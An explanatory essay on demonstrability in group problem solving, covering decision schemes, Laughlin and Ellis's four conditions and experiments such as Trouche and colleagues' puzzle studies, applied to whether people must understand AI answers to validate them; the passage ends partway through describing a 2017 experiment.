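# Demonstrability in human-AI collaboration: must people understand an answer to validate it?

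## How groups settle on an answer

Demonstrability, a concept from the psychology of small groups, is the degree to which someone with a correct answer can show the people who must accept it that it is correct. Psychologists use it to explain why groups make such uneven use of what their members know. A group can get an answer wrong even when one of its members has it right. *Basic Concepts In Group Problem Solving* (Laughlin, 2011) surveys experiments in which cooperative groups solve a wide range of problems better than individuals do. Yet *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) reports from earlier reviews that groups typically do worse than their most capable member.

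Something similar happens between one person and an AI system. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to work out what might be wrong with a patient described in a written scenario. Most of them could consult a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which newer models have since surpassed). When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. In conversation with participants, the figure fell to between 66 and 73 percent, partly because people left out symptoms. Participants' own final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases. So in about half of the conversations where the chatbot named a relevant condition, the user left it out of their final answer. Users also did little to filter out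 the chatbots' wrong suggestions. Of the conditions the chatbots mentioned, 34.0 percent were correct, compared with 38.7 percent of those that users wrote down.

### Tasks with and without a provable answer

How easily a group member with the correct answer can persuade the others depends a good deal on the task. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin placed tasks on a continuum from intellective to judgmental. An intellective task has an answer that someone can show to be correct within a verbal or mathematical system that the group shares. Working out what each of six friends owes for a dinner is intellective, since anyone who doubts the figure can redo the sum. Choosing the restaurant is judgmental, because it calls for evaluation or taste and has no demonstrably correct answer.

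Many tasks lie in between, such as inferring a rule from limited data. In an experiment that Laughlin used repeatedly, a group tries to discover a rule about playing cards. The online chapter *Group deliberation* gives "8s only" as one such rule. Suppose the group has learned that the eight of hearts and the eight of clubs both fit the rule. Anyone can then show that "red cards only" is wrong, because the eight of clubs is black. But "8s only" and "even cards only" are both still possible, and nobody can show which is right until the group sees more cards.

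*Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with sets of four people working independently. The groups matched the best of the four individuals at rejecting hypotheses that the evidence ruled out, but only the second best at finding the correct hypothesis.

A task's place on the continuum also depends on who is doing it. Kerr and colleagues point out that a task is intellective only to the extent that group members know the theory behind it and accept it when someone states it. An algebra problem has a provable answer, but the proof does little to persuade a group in which only one person knows algebra. In 1986 Laughlin and Ellis expressed this dependence as four conditions of demonstrability, one of which is that members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.

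### Decision schemes

A decision scheme is a rule that predicts a group's answer from its members' initial answers. The psychologist James Davis introduced the theory of decision schemes in 1973, and Kerr and colleagues set out how it works. The first step is to calculate the probability of each starting split, such as a group of five beginning with nobody right or with one member right. The decision scheme then gives, for each split, the probability that the group ends up with each possible answer. Multiplying these two probabilities for each split and adding the results gives the overall probability of each answer.

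A scheme of this kind summarises everything that happens between the initial answers and the final one, including argument, deference, forgetting and the wish to keep the peace, so two very different discussions can fit the same scheme. It need not be a voting procedure that anyone has agreed to.

Three schemes matter most here:

- **Truth wins:** one correct member is enough for the group to be correct.
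- **Truth-supported wins:** the group needs at least two correct members.
- **Majority:** the group adopts the answer that more than half of its members held at the start.

Laughlin expected groups to follow the "truth wins" scheme on tasks with highly demonstrable answers, "truth-supported wins" where answers are somewhat harder to demonstrate, and "majority" on judgmental tasks, where the number of members who favor each answer is the only evidence a group has. The majority scheme has the widest empirical support of those that Kerr and colleagues discuss. It describes how groups form attitudes, choose bets and reach jury verdicts.

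The baseline for truth wins is older than the theory of decision schemes. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, went back to a famous experiment by Shaw, who had given three puzzles to 21 individuals and to five groups of four. Two of the puzzles involved ferrying people across a river under awkward restrictions, and the third was the Tower of Hanoi, in which one moves a stack of discs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The groups did much better than the individuals, and Shaw credited the interaction among members. Lorge and Solomon asked how well the groups would have done if interaction had added nothing and each group had simply succeeded whenever it contained a solver. If an individual solves the problem with probability *p*, all *k* members fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

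$$P_{\text{truth wins}} = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Three of the 21 individuals solved the first puzzle, so the formula predicts that 46 percent of groups would solve it, and three of the five did. For the Tower of Hanoi it predicts 33 percent, and two of the five groups succeeded. With only five groups, neither difference means much. No individual solved the second puzzle, so the formula predicts that no group would, yet three of the five did. Lorge and Solomon suggested that group members can pool partial abilities, with one person seeing the first step and another the second.

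Their formula contains a strong assumption about the other members. It gives the probability that a group *contains* a solver, and this equals the probability that the group is right only if the rest always adopt the solver's answer. The other two schemes relax that assumption. Truth-supported wins subtracts the groups that have exactly one correct member:

$$P_{\text{truth-supported wins}} = 1-(1-p)^k-kp(1-p)^{k-1}$$

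Majority counts only the groups in which more than half of the members start out right:

$$P_{\text{majority}} = \sum_{j>k/2}\binom{k}{j}p^j(1-p)^{k-j}$$

This example uses a group of five in which each member is right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The table gives the probability of each starting position and the outcome under each scheme.

| Members right at the start | Probability | Truth wins | Truth-supported wins | Majority |
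|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.168 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 1 | 0.360 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | 0.309 | right | right | wrong |
| 3 | 0.132 | right | right | right |
| 4 | 0.028 | right | right | right |
| 5 | 0.002 | right | right | right |
| **Probability that the group is right** | | **0.83** | **0.47** | **0.16** |

The members know the same things in all three columns. Under truth wins, the group is nearly three times as likely to be right as a single member, and under majority it is about half as likely. The results differ only for groups that start with one or two correct members, which make up two thirds of all groups, and they depend on what the others do when they hear the correct answer. The gap widens as groups grow, and with eleven members the three probabilities are 0.98, 0.89 and 0.08.

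The majority figure somewhat understates group accuracy because it counts every group without a correct majority as wrong. If the mistaken members split among several wrong answers, two correct members may be the largest faction and could carry the group. Majority rule still generally magnifies whatever most members already believe, which helps when individuals are usually right and hurts when they are usually wrong. Kerr and colleagues describe this pattern in research on the conjunction error, the mistake of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. Groups made the error more often than individuals when it was common among individuals, and less often when it was rare.

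### What real groups do

Laughlin and various co-authors tested which scheme fits which task. In *Group size, member ability, and social decision schemes on an intellective task*, Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1975) gave 510 college students part of the Terman Concept Mastery Test, a difficult test of vocabulary and analogies. The students took it alone, then again either alone or in groups of two to five. Of nine schemes specified in advance, truth-supported wins fit best, and more clearly so in larger groups and in abler ones. A scheme derived from 240 earlier groups fit better still. It added to truth-supported wins a strong pressure on a lone correct member to conform, and some success in groups where no member had known the answer. No scheme that only selects among the members' initial answers can explain those successes, which resemble what happened with Shaw's second puzzle.

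A year later the researchers kept the groups the same and varied the task. Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976), in *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*, gave 501 female high school students two tests. On the Remote Associates Test, which asks for one word that links three others, truth wins fit best. On the Otis test of general mental ability, groups followed truth-supported wins when three or four members knew the answer, but a lone correct member again faced strong conformity pressure. A plausible reason is that Remote Associates answers are easier to recognize as correct. Given "falling", "actor" and "dust", few people who hear "star" need an argument for it. Many answers on a general ability test are less obvious, so a student who is outnumbered three to one has to explain hers.

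Groups can fail to agree on the correct answer even when a puzzle is strictly logical. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and choose which ones to turn over to test a rule. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, reanalysed 100 human groups that had discussed this puzzle. Eleven percent ended in full agreement on the correct cards and 13 percent in full agreement on wrong ones. The rest did not end unanimously, partly because about a fifth of participants never posted a message and the scoring used their last recorded selections. Some of the groups that agreed on a wrong answer may have started with no correct member, so these figures do not separate failures to find the correct answer from failures to recognise it.

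Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018), in *The more the merrier?*, separated the difficulty of solving a problem from the difficulty of checking a solution. They used two puzzles that people found equally hard to solve, with a little under a fifth of participants succeeding on the hard version of each. One puzzle asked for a closed loop through a network that visits every point exactly once. The other was a game called Geography, in which two players take turns extending a path until one of them cannot move, and participants had to find a winning move. Each participant then accepted or rejected a correct solution and a wrong one. Among those who had failed to solve the loop puzzle, 88 percent accepted the correct solution and 94 percent rejected the wrong one. For Geography the figures were 36 and 45 percent, which is worse than chance, since non-solvers accepted the wrong solution more often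 than the correct one. People can check a proposed loop by tracing it, but to confirm a winning move they have to work through the opponent's possible replies.

Recognition alone can change how often a group succeeds. In the model that Amir and colleagues propose, a group succeeds if at least one member solves the problem, a majority accepts the correct solution and a majority rejects the wrong one. If solvers always judge correctly, the group of five from the table is right with probability 0.83 at the loop puzzle's recognition rates, the same as under truth wins, but only 0.35 at Geography's. In simulations based on the Geography results, performance peaked at twelve members and then declined, because further members hardly raised the chance of having a solver but made it more certain that a mistaken majority would prevail. The participants never talked to one another, so no solver could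 argue for the right move. Discussion might have helped some of these groups succeed.

### A user and an AI as a group of two

A person who consults an AI system forms a very small group with it, in which the AI proposes an answer and the person decides. Well before chatbots, psychologists ran experiments on this arrangement between people, which they called the judge-advisor system. Participants in these experiments would do better if they took more advice, according to *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, which also argues that their caution makes sense in a world where too much trust can do harm.

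Demonstrability also matters in these lopsided pairs. In *Demonstrability, Difficulty and Persuasion*, Hoffmann, Chesney and colleagues had paid advisors deal repeatedly with clients, and varied how difficult the solutions were and how easily an advisor could demonstrate them. Advisors were more persuasive when solutions were easier to demonstrate and less persuasive when solutions were more difficult. The researchers attribute this pattern to advisors who lacked confidence. That explanation may not apply to an AI system whose prose sounds equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

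The same decision schemes apply to a user working with an AI. Suppose the user alone would be right with probability 0.3 and the AI with probability 0.9, and that their errors are independent. A user who never changes their mind is right 30 percent of the time, and one who always accepts the AI's answer is right 90 percent of the time. A user who recognises the correct answer whenever either of them has it is right 1 − (0.7 × 0.1), or 93 percent, of the time, which is truth wins for a group of two. Recognition improves little on blind acceptance here because the AI is rarely wrong. If the AI were right only half the time, blind acceptance would yield 50 percent and recognition 65 percent.

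*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) measured how far actual users fall below that ceiling. Participants answered questions and then saw advice from a language model, which was correct exactly half the time by design. With the advice, they were right on 46.1 percent of questions. The score would have been 62.1 percent if each question had gone to whichever partner was right, and 50 percent if participants had accepted all the advice. Because the error rate was artificial, the results are a poor guide to how accurate people are with current systems, but the experiment is a good test of whether people can tell right advice from wrong.

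People also ask AI systems questions that they could not have answered themselves, and the outcome then depends on what they do with the AI's answer. This raises the question of whether the person who decides must understand the answer to validate it. If not, something other than that person's own knowledge, such as a formal proof check, a track record or another judge's verdict, has to separate right answers from wrong ones.

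## The four conditions of demonstrability

Research on groups offers a fairly exact account of what people must know before a correct answer can win them over. Laughlin and Ellis (1986), in *Demonstrability and social combination processes on mathematical intellective tasks*, set out four conditions that make an answer demonstrable:

1. The group agrees on a verbal or mathematical system for working on the problem.
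2. There is enough information to reach a solution within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise and accept a correct solution when someone proposes it.
4. The member with the correct solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it to the others.

The third condition, recognition, matters most when the person deciding could not have found the answer alone. The other three can also fail in ways that are easy to overlook.

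People can fail to agree on a system because of a single word. If two colleagues disagree about whether "biweekly" means twice a week or every two weeks, they won't agree on how many biweekly meetings fit into March, even if both count correctly.

A group can meet the information condition even when none of its members does. *Group Cognition* (Levine and Smith, 2013) describes experiments in which a group chooses between two job candidates. Most of the facts favour candidate A, but the researchers show each member only a few of these, while showing everyone the facts that favour B. The members could work out that A is better by pooling what they know, but they often talk about the facts they all share and choose B. This tendency is weaker when they believe that the task has a demonstrably correct answer.

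The person who has the correct answer must be both able and willing to demonstrate it. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) gives the example of someone who guesses correctly on a multiple-choice test but cannot show anyone why the answer is correct. Other people could demonstrate their answer but don't want to. Levine and Smith imagine brewers searching for a better beer recipe, who gain by sharing a good one if they all work for the same company but by keeping it secret if they are competitors.

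Levine and Smith describe the conditions as jointly necessary and sufficient, and add that few tasks meet them all. That is one reason they treat demonstrability as a matter of degree.

### Who proposed the conditions, and how they fared on mathematics

Later authors credit the four conditions to different people. Fok and Weld, who apply the conditions to advice from AI in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), attribute them to Laughlin and an earlier co-author, Adamopoulos. Levine and Smith attribute them to Laughlin and Ellis, and credit the distinction between intellective and judgmental tasks to a 1980 chapter by Laughlin alone.

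The second account has better support. Trouche and colleagues quote the demonstration condition word for word from the 1986 paper. Bonner and colleagues (2022) revised the whole concept in *The Theory and Measurement of Expertise-Based Problem Solving in Organizational Teams*. They cite Laughlin's chapter and the 1986 paper but nothing by Laughlin and Adamopoulos. Most likely the distinction between kinds of task came first, and Laughlin and Ellis then specified what makes an answer demonstrable.

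They tested the idea on mathematical problems, where the conditions should be easiest to meet. People who have been through school share the system, a well-posed problem contains the information it needs, and one person can show another a worked solution. One correct member should therefore be enough for the group to reach the answer. This decision scheme, called "truth wins", describes the groups best. Trouche and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that discussion significantly improves adults' performance on such problems. Levine and Smith contrast the result with those for vocabulary, general knowledge and analogies, where a group usually needs two correct members, as in the 1975 experiment with the Terman test.

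Group results fit the "truth wins" scheme, which shows that groups behaved as if all four conditions held. This is weaker evidence that each condition actually held, because very different discussions can produce results that fit the same scheme. Aramovich and Larson (2013) noted in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups* that few researchers had watched groups at work, so it was unclear how much the members with the correct answer actually demonstrated it.

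Demonstrability cannot explain why truth wins on a task if the only evidence that the task is demonstrable is that truth wins on it. Researchers can avoid this circularity by measuring the conditions separately from the outcome. Amir and colleagues did this for recognition by asking people who had failed a puzzle to judge proposed solutions to it.

### What recognition requires

The recognition condition requires a person to know the system in which the problem is set, which takes much less than the ability to solve it. A person who has never finished a hard sudoku can confirm that a completed grid is right by checking that each row, column and box contains every digit once. Finding the solution takes technique and patience that checking it does not. If the condition required the ability to solve the problem, it would be useless, because only people who didn't need help could meet it.

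The condition also combines recognising a correct solution, which is a matter of knowledge, with accepting it, which is an act. Either can happen without the other. A manager may see that a junior colleague is right and still refuse to give way, and a patient may accept a doctor's correct diagnosis without being able to tell that it is correct. Levine and Smith mention only recognition in their summary of the conditions, whereas Fok and Weld include both.

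The patient's situation matters more for people who use AI. A user who accepts everything an AI system tells them looks just like someone who recognises each correct answer on its merits, until the AI is wrong. Laughlin and Ellis's condition doesn't address that case, because it covers only correct solutions. Elsewhere Levine and Smith describe the members of groups working on highly demonstrable tasks as able to verify "any proposed answer", which includes seeing that a wrong one is wrong. This standard is more demanding and closer to what a user needs from day to day.

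Recognition depends on what the listener knows, so it can be partial when that knowledge is partial. An accountant reading an AI system's tax advice might be able to confirm the arithmetic and the tax bands, but not a claim about how a foreign court treats trusts.

Partial recognition can be worth less than it seems. The earlier example had a user who would be right 30 percent of the time alone and an AI that is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. Suppose this user never gives up a correct answer of their own and never adopts a wrong one from the AI, but recognises the AI's correct answers only with probability *r*. When the user starts out wrong and the AI is right, which happens in 0.7 × 0.9 = 63 percent of cases, everything depends on *r*:

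$$P(\text{right}) = 0.3 + 0.63\,r$$

A user who recognises half of the AI's correct answers ends up right about 62 percent of the time. That is twice as often as when working alone, but far below the 90 percent they would get by accepting every answer. To match that 90 percent, the user must recognise just over 95 percent of the AI's correct answers. The more accurate the AI is, the more a careful but poorly informed user loses by accepting only answers they recognise as correct.

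### Teams that last and know different things

Laughlin's groups typically met once to work on problems with one right answer each. Bonner and colleagues argued that the conditions, as they stood, were poorly suited to organisational teams, which stay together, combine different kinds of expertise and take on complex tasks with many parts.

The original conditions divide a group into members who have the solution and members who do not, which fits poorly when expertise is spread across a team. In a team designing a bridge, the structural engineer has the answer about loads but relies on the geologist about soil, so each has to demonstrate some things and recognise others. Every member may be unable to recognise that the whole design is correct, and parts of it, such as how the bridge should look, have no provable answer. As the team keeps working together, members also learn whom to believe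 and may stop examining each other's reasons.

AI agents add to the difficulty. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) describes a science team in which several people could be needed to check a single analysis by an AI agent. The team's shared code and analyses rarely made clear who had to check which part, or why. The recognition condition might then hold for the team as a whole but fail in practice, because each member assumes that a colleague has checked.

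Bonner and colleagues recast each condition to apply more widely while keeping its original purpose. Niccum (2022), in *Task demonstrability a key component for how groups solve problems most effectively*, reports some of the new elements from an interview with co-author Nate Meikle. They include having sufficient information, recognising that other people's proposals are correct, and demonstrating that one's own are, with social factors counted under demonstration. One statement from their work is "My group had a shared understanding of what we were trying to do." This seems to derive from the shared-system condition, although agreeing on a goal is a looser requirement than agreeing on the rules of algebra.

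The attention to social factors fills a gap in Laughlin and Ellis's conditions. Meikle gives the example of a newcomer to a football team whose good suggestion gets little attention because an established veteran has more status. The newcomer might have all the ability, motivation and time that the conditions require and still not be heard. Members can also have mixed motives, such as wanting the right answer but wanting even more to please the boss.

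To measure demonstrability, the researchers wrote 42 statements about how a group works. About 200 people rated how well each statement matched the descriptions of the four elements, and the researchers kept the 12 that matched best. Another group of about 200 people then used those 12 to rate a team project they had worked on. The questionnaire lets researchers measure the conditions separately from the outcome, which they need to do to avoid the circularity described above. But it records what members believe about their team, so a team that confidently agreed on a wrong answer could rate itself highly at recognising correct proposals. Amir and colleagues had a more objective measure because they knew which solutions were correct, but that method only works for problems whose answers the researchers already have.

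Meikle also recalls a demonstration by the physicist Richard Feynman at a meeting of the team investigating the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Feynman compressed a piece of the booster rockets' O-ring material in a clamp and put it in ice water. The material stayed compressed for a while, so a cold seal could not have closed the gap it was meant to close. People could see this without knowing much about rockets, so a well-chosen demonstration can reduce how much people need to know to recognize a correct answer. Feynman's audience still had to trust that the sample was the right material and that this seal was the one that mattered.

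### An algebra problem and a drug interaction

Two invented cases show how the conditions apply to a person who consults an AI system. In the first, a student asks for every solution of the equation *x*³ − 6*x*² + 11*x* − 6 = 0, and the AI gives 1, 2 and 3. The student can substitute a number for *x* but has never learned to solve cubic equations.

The student and the AI's answer share a system, school algebra, and the equation contains all the necessary information. The AI can also demonstrate its answer by setting out its working and explaining any step again. Motivation has no obvious counterpart in an AI system, but in practice it amounts to whether the system supplies working that the student can follow or just the three numbers.

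Substitution meets the recognition condition only in part. The student can put 1, 2 and 3 into the equation and see that each gives zero, but the question asked for every solution, and this test cannot show that there are no others. If the AI had left out the 3, the other two numbers would still have passed, and the student would have accepted an incomplete answer. To rule out a fourth solution, the student has to know that an equation whose highest power is *x*³ has at most three solutions. A student who knows this meets all four conditions.

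The student may also copy the answer into an exercise book without substituting it back to check, which is probably the most common way for this case to go wrong. Laughlin and Ellis listed motivation and time among what the person demonstrating an answer needs, but held that the listeners need only knowledge. That made sense for a small group in a laboratory, where the listeners have nothing else to do. A student using an AI system under a deadline may know enough to check the answer but not do it.

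In the second case, a person who takes the cholesterol-lowering drug simvastatin has just received a prescription for the antibiotic clarithromycin and asks an AI whether the two are safe together. The AI correctly advises against the combination. It explains that clarithromycin blocks an enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, so simvastatin builds up in the blood and can damage muscle.

Here the shared system condition is only weakly met, because the person probably agrees that pharmacology is the right way to settle the matter but does not know any. The information condition is also in doubt, because a full answer may depend on the dose, other medicines and the person's kidney function, and someone without medical training may not know that these things matter. Participants in the study by Bean, Payne and colleagues left out symptoms, perhaps for similar reasons.

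Even with all of that information, the recognition condition would fail. Suppose the prescription had been for azithromycin, a related antibiotic that has little effect on the enzyme, and the AI had given the same explanation with the name changed. The warning would then rest on a false claim, but a layperson would find it just as convincing. More explanation would not help much, since each further sentence about enzymes would be another claim the person cannot check. The AI has the ability and the time to demonstrate the answer, but the listener has no way to use the demonstration. This person may well accept the correct advice and be safer for it, but without recognising that it is correct, they meet only the "accept" half of the condition.

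The layperson could sensibly check the advice by asking a pharmacist or reading the leaflet in the box, but would then be relying on someone else's knowledge of pharmacology. In a puzzle group that works without outside help, only the members can recognize a correct answer.

### The argument that users must understand

One could argue from these conditions that people must understand the answers they get from AI. The argument involves a comparison between collaboration and deference, which means accepting whatever the AI says.

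- Premise 1: Collaboration adds accuracy only if the user accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones.
- Premise 2: To do that, the person who decides must be able to recognise correctness.
- Premise 3: Recognising that an answer is correct requires understanding it.
- Conclusion: Users who do not understand an AI's answers gain nothing from collaboration beyond what deference would give them.

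The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and a little algebra supports the first of them. Suppose a question has one correct answer and the AI gives it with probability *q*. The user accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, and after rejecting a wrong answer finds the right one with probability *s*. Rejecting a right answer always leads to a wrong one. The user is then right with probability

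$$P(\text{right}) = qa + (1-q)(1-b)s$$

Deference means that *a* and *b* are both 1, which gives *q*. Now suppose that the user sometimes rejects answers but cannot tell right from wrong, so that *a* and *b* have the same value *c*. The formula becomes

$$P(\text{right}) = c\,q + (1-c)\,(1-q)s$$

This is a weighted average of *q* and (1 − *q*)*s*. If the AI is right at least half of the time, (1 − *q*)*s* cannot exceed *q*, so neither can the average. Such a user does no better than one who defers, and usually does worse. If the AI is wrong more than half of the time, a user might gain by contradicting it, but people would soon stop consulting such a system.

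Premise 1 gives a necessary but not sufficient condition. A user who accepts 95 percent of the right answers and only half of the wrong ones is telling them apart. But if the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the user can correct 40 percent of the wrong answers they reject, their accuracy is 87.5 percent, which is lower than the AI's alone. They lose 4.5 percentage points by rejecting right answers and gain only 2 by correcting wrong ones.

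The second premise is more open to doubt. Something has to separate right answers from wrong ones, but the premise says it must be the knowledge of the person who decides. This was close to true for a group of students around a table, who had nothing else to rely on. A person using an AI system today, however, might accept only answers that pass a mechanical check. They would then accept right answers more readily than wrong ones without being able to judge any of them. A defender of the premise can reply that this user has in effect stopped deciding and is deferring to the check instead.

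Premise 3 goes beyond the original theory. Laughlin and Ellis required listeners to know enough to recognise a correct solution, but not to understand why it is correct well enough to explain it or solve a similar problem. The student who substitutes 2 into the equation and gets zero has established that 2 is a solution, but may not know how it was found. However, the same student would have accepted a list with one solution missing, and understanding such equations would have prevented this mistake. How far the premise holds may depend on how often real questions are like "Is 2 a solution?" rather than "Are these all of them?"

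The conclusion also allows that people can benefit enormously from AI answers they do not understand, by deferring to a system more accurate than they are. But, as Fok and Weld observe, a policy of deferring to the AI because of its past performance cannot make the pair more accurate than the AI alone. The user accepts all of the AI's mistakes along with its correct answers and, if the argument is sound, could catch those mistakes only by understanding the answers.

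## Whether people accept right answers because they understand them

A group usually solves a mathematical problem if one member has the correct answer. The recognition condition suggests that this is because the other members know enough to see that the answer is correct. But a group that always deferred to its most confident member would also get the answer right whenever that member was right.

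Trouche and colleagues tested two competing explanations for why group members accept a right answer. The argument explanation is that the member with the right answer has better reasons, and the others change their minds because they understand those reasons. The confidence explanation is that people who are right tend to be more confident, and the others respond to that confidence.

If arguments matter most, a sound argument should persuade people even when it comes on a sheet of paper from an unknown student. If confidence matters most, the most confident people should be the hardest to persuade, and a group should follow its most confident member even when someone else has the right answer. Only the argument explanation predicts that people will do better on new problems of the same kind, because deferring to a confident colleague doesn't teach them how to solve those problems.

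### The price of a ball

A bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Most people say 10 cents. These two arguments are close to ones that participants read:

- **Unsound:** The bat costs $1.00 and the total is $1.10, so the ball must cost 10 cents.
- **Sound:** If the ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, the bat costs a dollar more and the total is $1.10.

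The error in the unsound argument is reading "a dollar more than the ball" as "a dollar". A $1.00 bat costs only 90 cents more than a 10-cent ball.

In Experiment 1, 42 students in Paris tried to solve this puzzle and two others like it. After each one, they read an earlier participant's argument and could change their answer. The researchers chose arguments of similar length, with no phrases such as "it's obvious" or "I guess". In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and 18 times (45 percent) the student switched. In 35 cases, a student with the right answer read an argument for the wrong one, and nobody switched.

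The students who kept their right answers had mostly worked them out, so they were in a good position to spot the mistake. The 18 switches are more interesting, but they don't quite show that the students understood the answer. The sound argument confirms that 5 cents fits both facts but doesn't show how to find that number, so a student could follow it and still be unable to solve the problem with different prices.

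### Who changes their mind

Experiment 2 used a logic puzzle. Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, whether or not Linda is married. If she is, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that they cannot tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

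Of 215 people who tried the puzzle online, 166 gave the usual wrong answer for the usual reason. After reading a sound argument, 65 of them (39 percent) switched to the right answer, and 62 of those then wrote a correct justification of their own. Only 19 people had correctly justified the right answer before reading an argument, and none of them gave it up when they read an argument against it.

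Confidence did not predict who would switch. Among people who were wrong, 42 percent of the more confident half changed their minds, compared with 36 percent of the less confident half, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who thought most highly of their own reasons were more likely to switch than the rest. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument was simple enough to give some people a sudden insight before they began to defend their old view.

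People might also have been responding to how the argument sounded. To test this, the researchers changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which made "cannot tell" correct and the argument about Linda invalid. Only one of the 26 people who answered "cannot tell" switched after reading the argument. When the same arguments accompanied the original question, 42 percent of the people who had answered "cannot tell" switched. This difference is the best evidence in the series that people respond to an argument's logic rather than to how it sounds.

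### Solving new problems

In Experiment 3, students in Switzerland worked on the Linda puzzle alone and then discussed it in groups of three to five. The analysis covers 87 students in 22 groups. The share who answered correctly rose from 22 percent alone to 63 percent after discussion. All 11 groups that included a member who had been right alone ended up right, including four whose most confident member had started out wrong. In five of the 11, one person convinced others who had all agreed on the wrong answer.

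The researchers left out one group that had rejected "yes" even though a member had solved the puzzle. The group argued that "married" and "not married" do not cover everyone, since a widower might fit neither. These students followed the logic but did not accept the system in which the puzzle has a provable answer.

Afterwards the students worked alone on two new problems. One had the same structure as the Linda puzzle but was about dog owners on different floors of a building. The correct answer to the other was "cannot be determined", so a student who had only learned to say "yes" would get it wrong. Thirty-nine percent of the students solved both problems, including 31 of the 55 who had left the discussion with the right answer.

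Trouche and colleagues describe those 55 as convinced by the discussion, but 19 of them had solved the original puzzle alone. If all 19 also solved the new problems, then only 12 of the 36 students persuaded by others did, so the share could be as low as a third. Some of the students who failed may have understood the Linda puzzle and made a mistake on one of the new problems. Still, 24 of the 55 could not reliably apply the reasoning to new problems, even though they had just agreed on a correct answer, most of them after talking to someone who could justify it.

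Experiment 4 repeated the procedure with 151 French children aged about ten, using three arithmetic puzzles. In one version of the first, three birds take 30 minutes to fly around a mountain, and the children had to say how long four birds would take (also 30 minutes). In the second, Julie's favourite book is 33rd from the left and 44th from the right on her shelf, and the children had to say how many books she has (76, because adding the two numbers counts her favourite twice). The third was about a stamp collector's profit.

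| Puzzle | Right alone | Right after discussion | Groups with a correct member that ended up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 7% | 31% | 6 of 6 |
| Books | 13% | 61% | 8 of 9 |
| Stamps | 25% | 56% | 8 of 13 |

Each class discussed two of the puzzles, and an experimenter explained the third, which varied between classes. After an explanation, between 55 and 57 percent of the children, depending on the puzzle, solved a new version alone. Among children whose discussion group had included someone with the right answer, 63 percent did so for birds, 56 percent for books and 44 percent for stamps. None of these figures differs significantly from the result after an explanation. The discussion figures again include children who already knew the answer, so they somewhat overstate the effect of discussion.

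### When confidence wins

The stamp puzzle was an exception. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it again for €90. The profit is €20, because the collector spends €140 and receives €160. Many people say €10, reasoning that the collector loses €10 by buying the stamp back for more than it sold for. In four groups, the children with the right answer were on average less confident than the others, and only one of those groups answered correctly.

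Trouche and colleagues think a child who can do the sum may still be unable to explain what is wrong with the story about losing €10. This is plausible, because in an earlier experiment far fewer people gave the wrong answer when the collector traded two different objects and so bought nothing back. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they say it needs further testing.

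Other research gives confidence a larger role. Koriat (2015) cites six studies in which more confident members had more influence on a group's decision. In one of them, *The social influence of confidence in group decision making* (Zarnoth and Sniezek, 1997), tasks ranged from judgmental to intellective, and confidence predicted influence best on the intellective ones. If people judged provable answers by their proofs, one would expect confidence to predict influence least well on those tasks. On easy mathematical problems, all 24 pairs whose more confident member was right adopted that member's answer, but seven of the 12 pairs whose more confident member was wrong adopted the wrong answer. These seven count against the argument explanation only where the less confident member had the right answer and could have defended it.

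Aramovich and Larson also found that confidence influenced discussions more than correctness did, partly because members who were alone in having the right answer and doubted it tended to keep quiet. In their study, members with the right answer were more likely to demonstrate it when they were in the minority. This saves the group time, but it means that a group that starts with a correct majority can settle on the right answer without anyone explaining it to the rest.

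A good reply to some of this evidence is that some people with the right answer only guessed it. They will probably be unsure, and will lose the discussion because they can't show why the answer is right. Aramovich and Larson raised this possibility themselves. Trouche and colleagues dealt with it in most of their experiments by counting an answer as correct only if the participant had justified it properly.

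This made the test cleaner but narrower. It shows that people who fully understand a short puzzle can usually convince others, however confident those others are. Outside the laboratory, people often have the right answer but only partly understand why it is right, and these experiments provide little evidence about how well such people convince others.

### Answers without arguments

Discussion improves reasoning perhaps most strikingly on the Wason selection task. In a typical version, participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose the A and the 4. The correct choice is the A and the 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could. Trouche and colleagues report that in Moshman and Geil's *Collaborative reasoning*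 (1998), 70 to 80 percent of participants solved the task in small groups, compared with 10 to 20 percent individually.

Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015), in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, asked members of the public in three countries, European managers and psychologists of reasoning to estimate this gain, and every sample guessed too low. But the gain is not guaranteed, since few of the groups that Shao reanalysed fully agreed on the correct cards.

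Seeing the right answer could be enough to make people rethink their own. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017) tested this in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* with 226 students in 12 classes, using the bat-and-ball and Linda puzzles. The students first worked alone for several minutes. In six classes they then discussed the puzzle with their neighbours, and in the other six they could look at their neighbours' answers but not talk.

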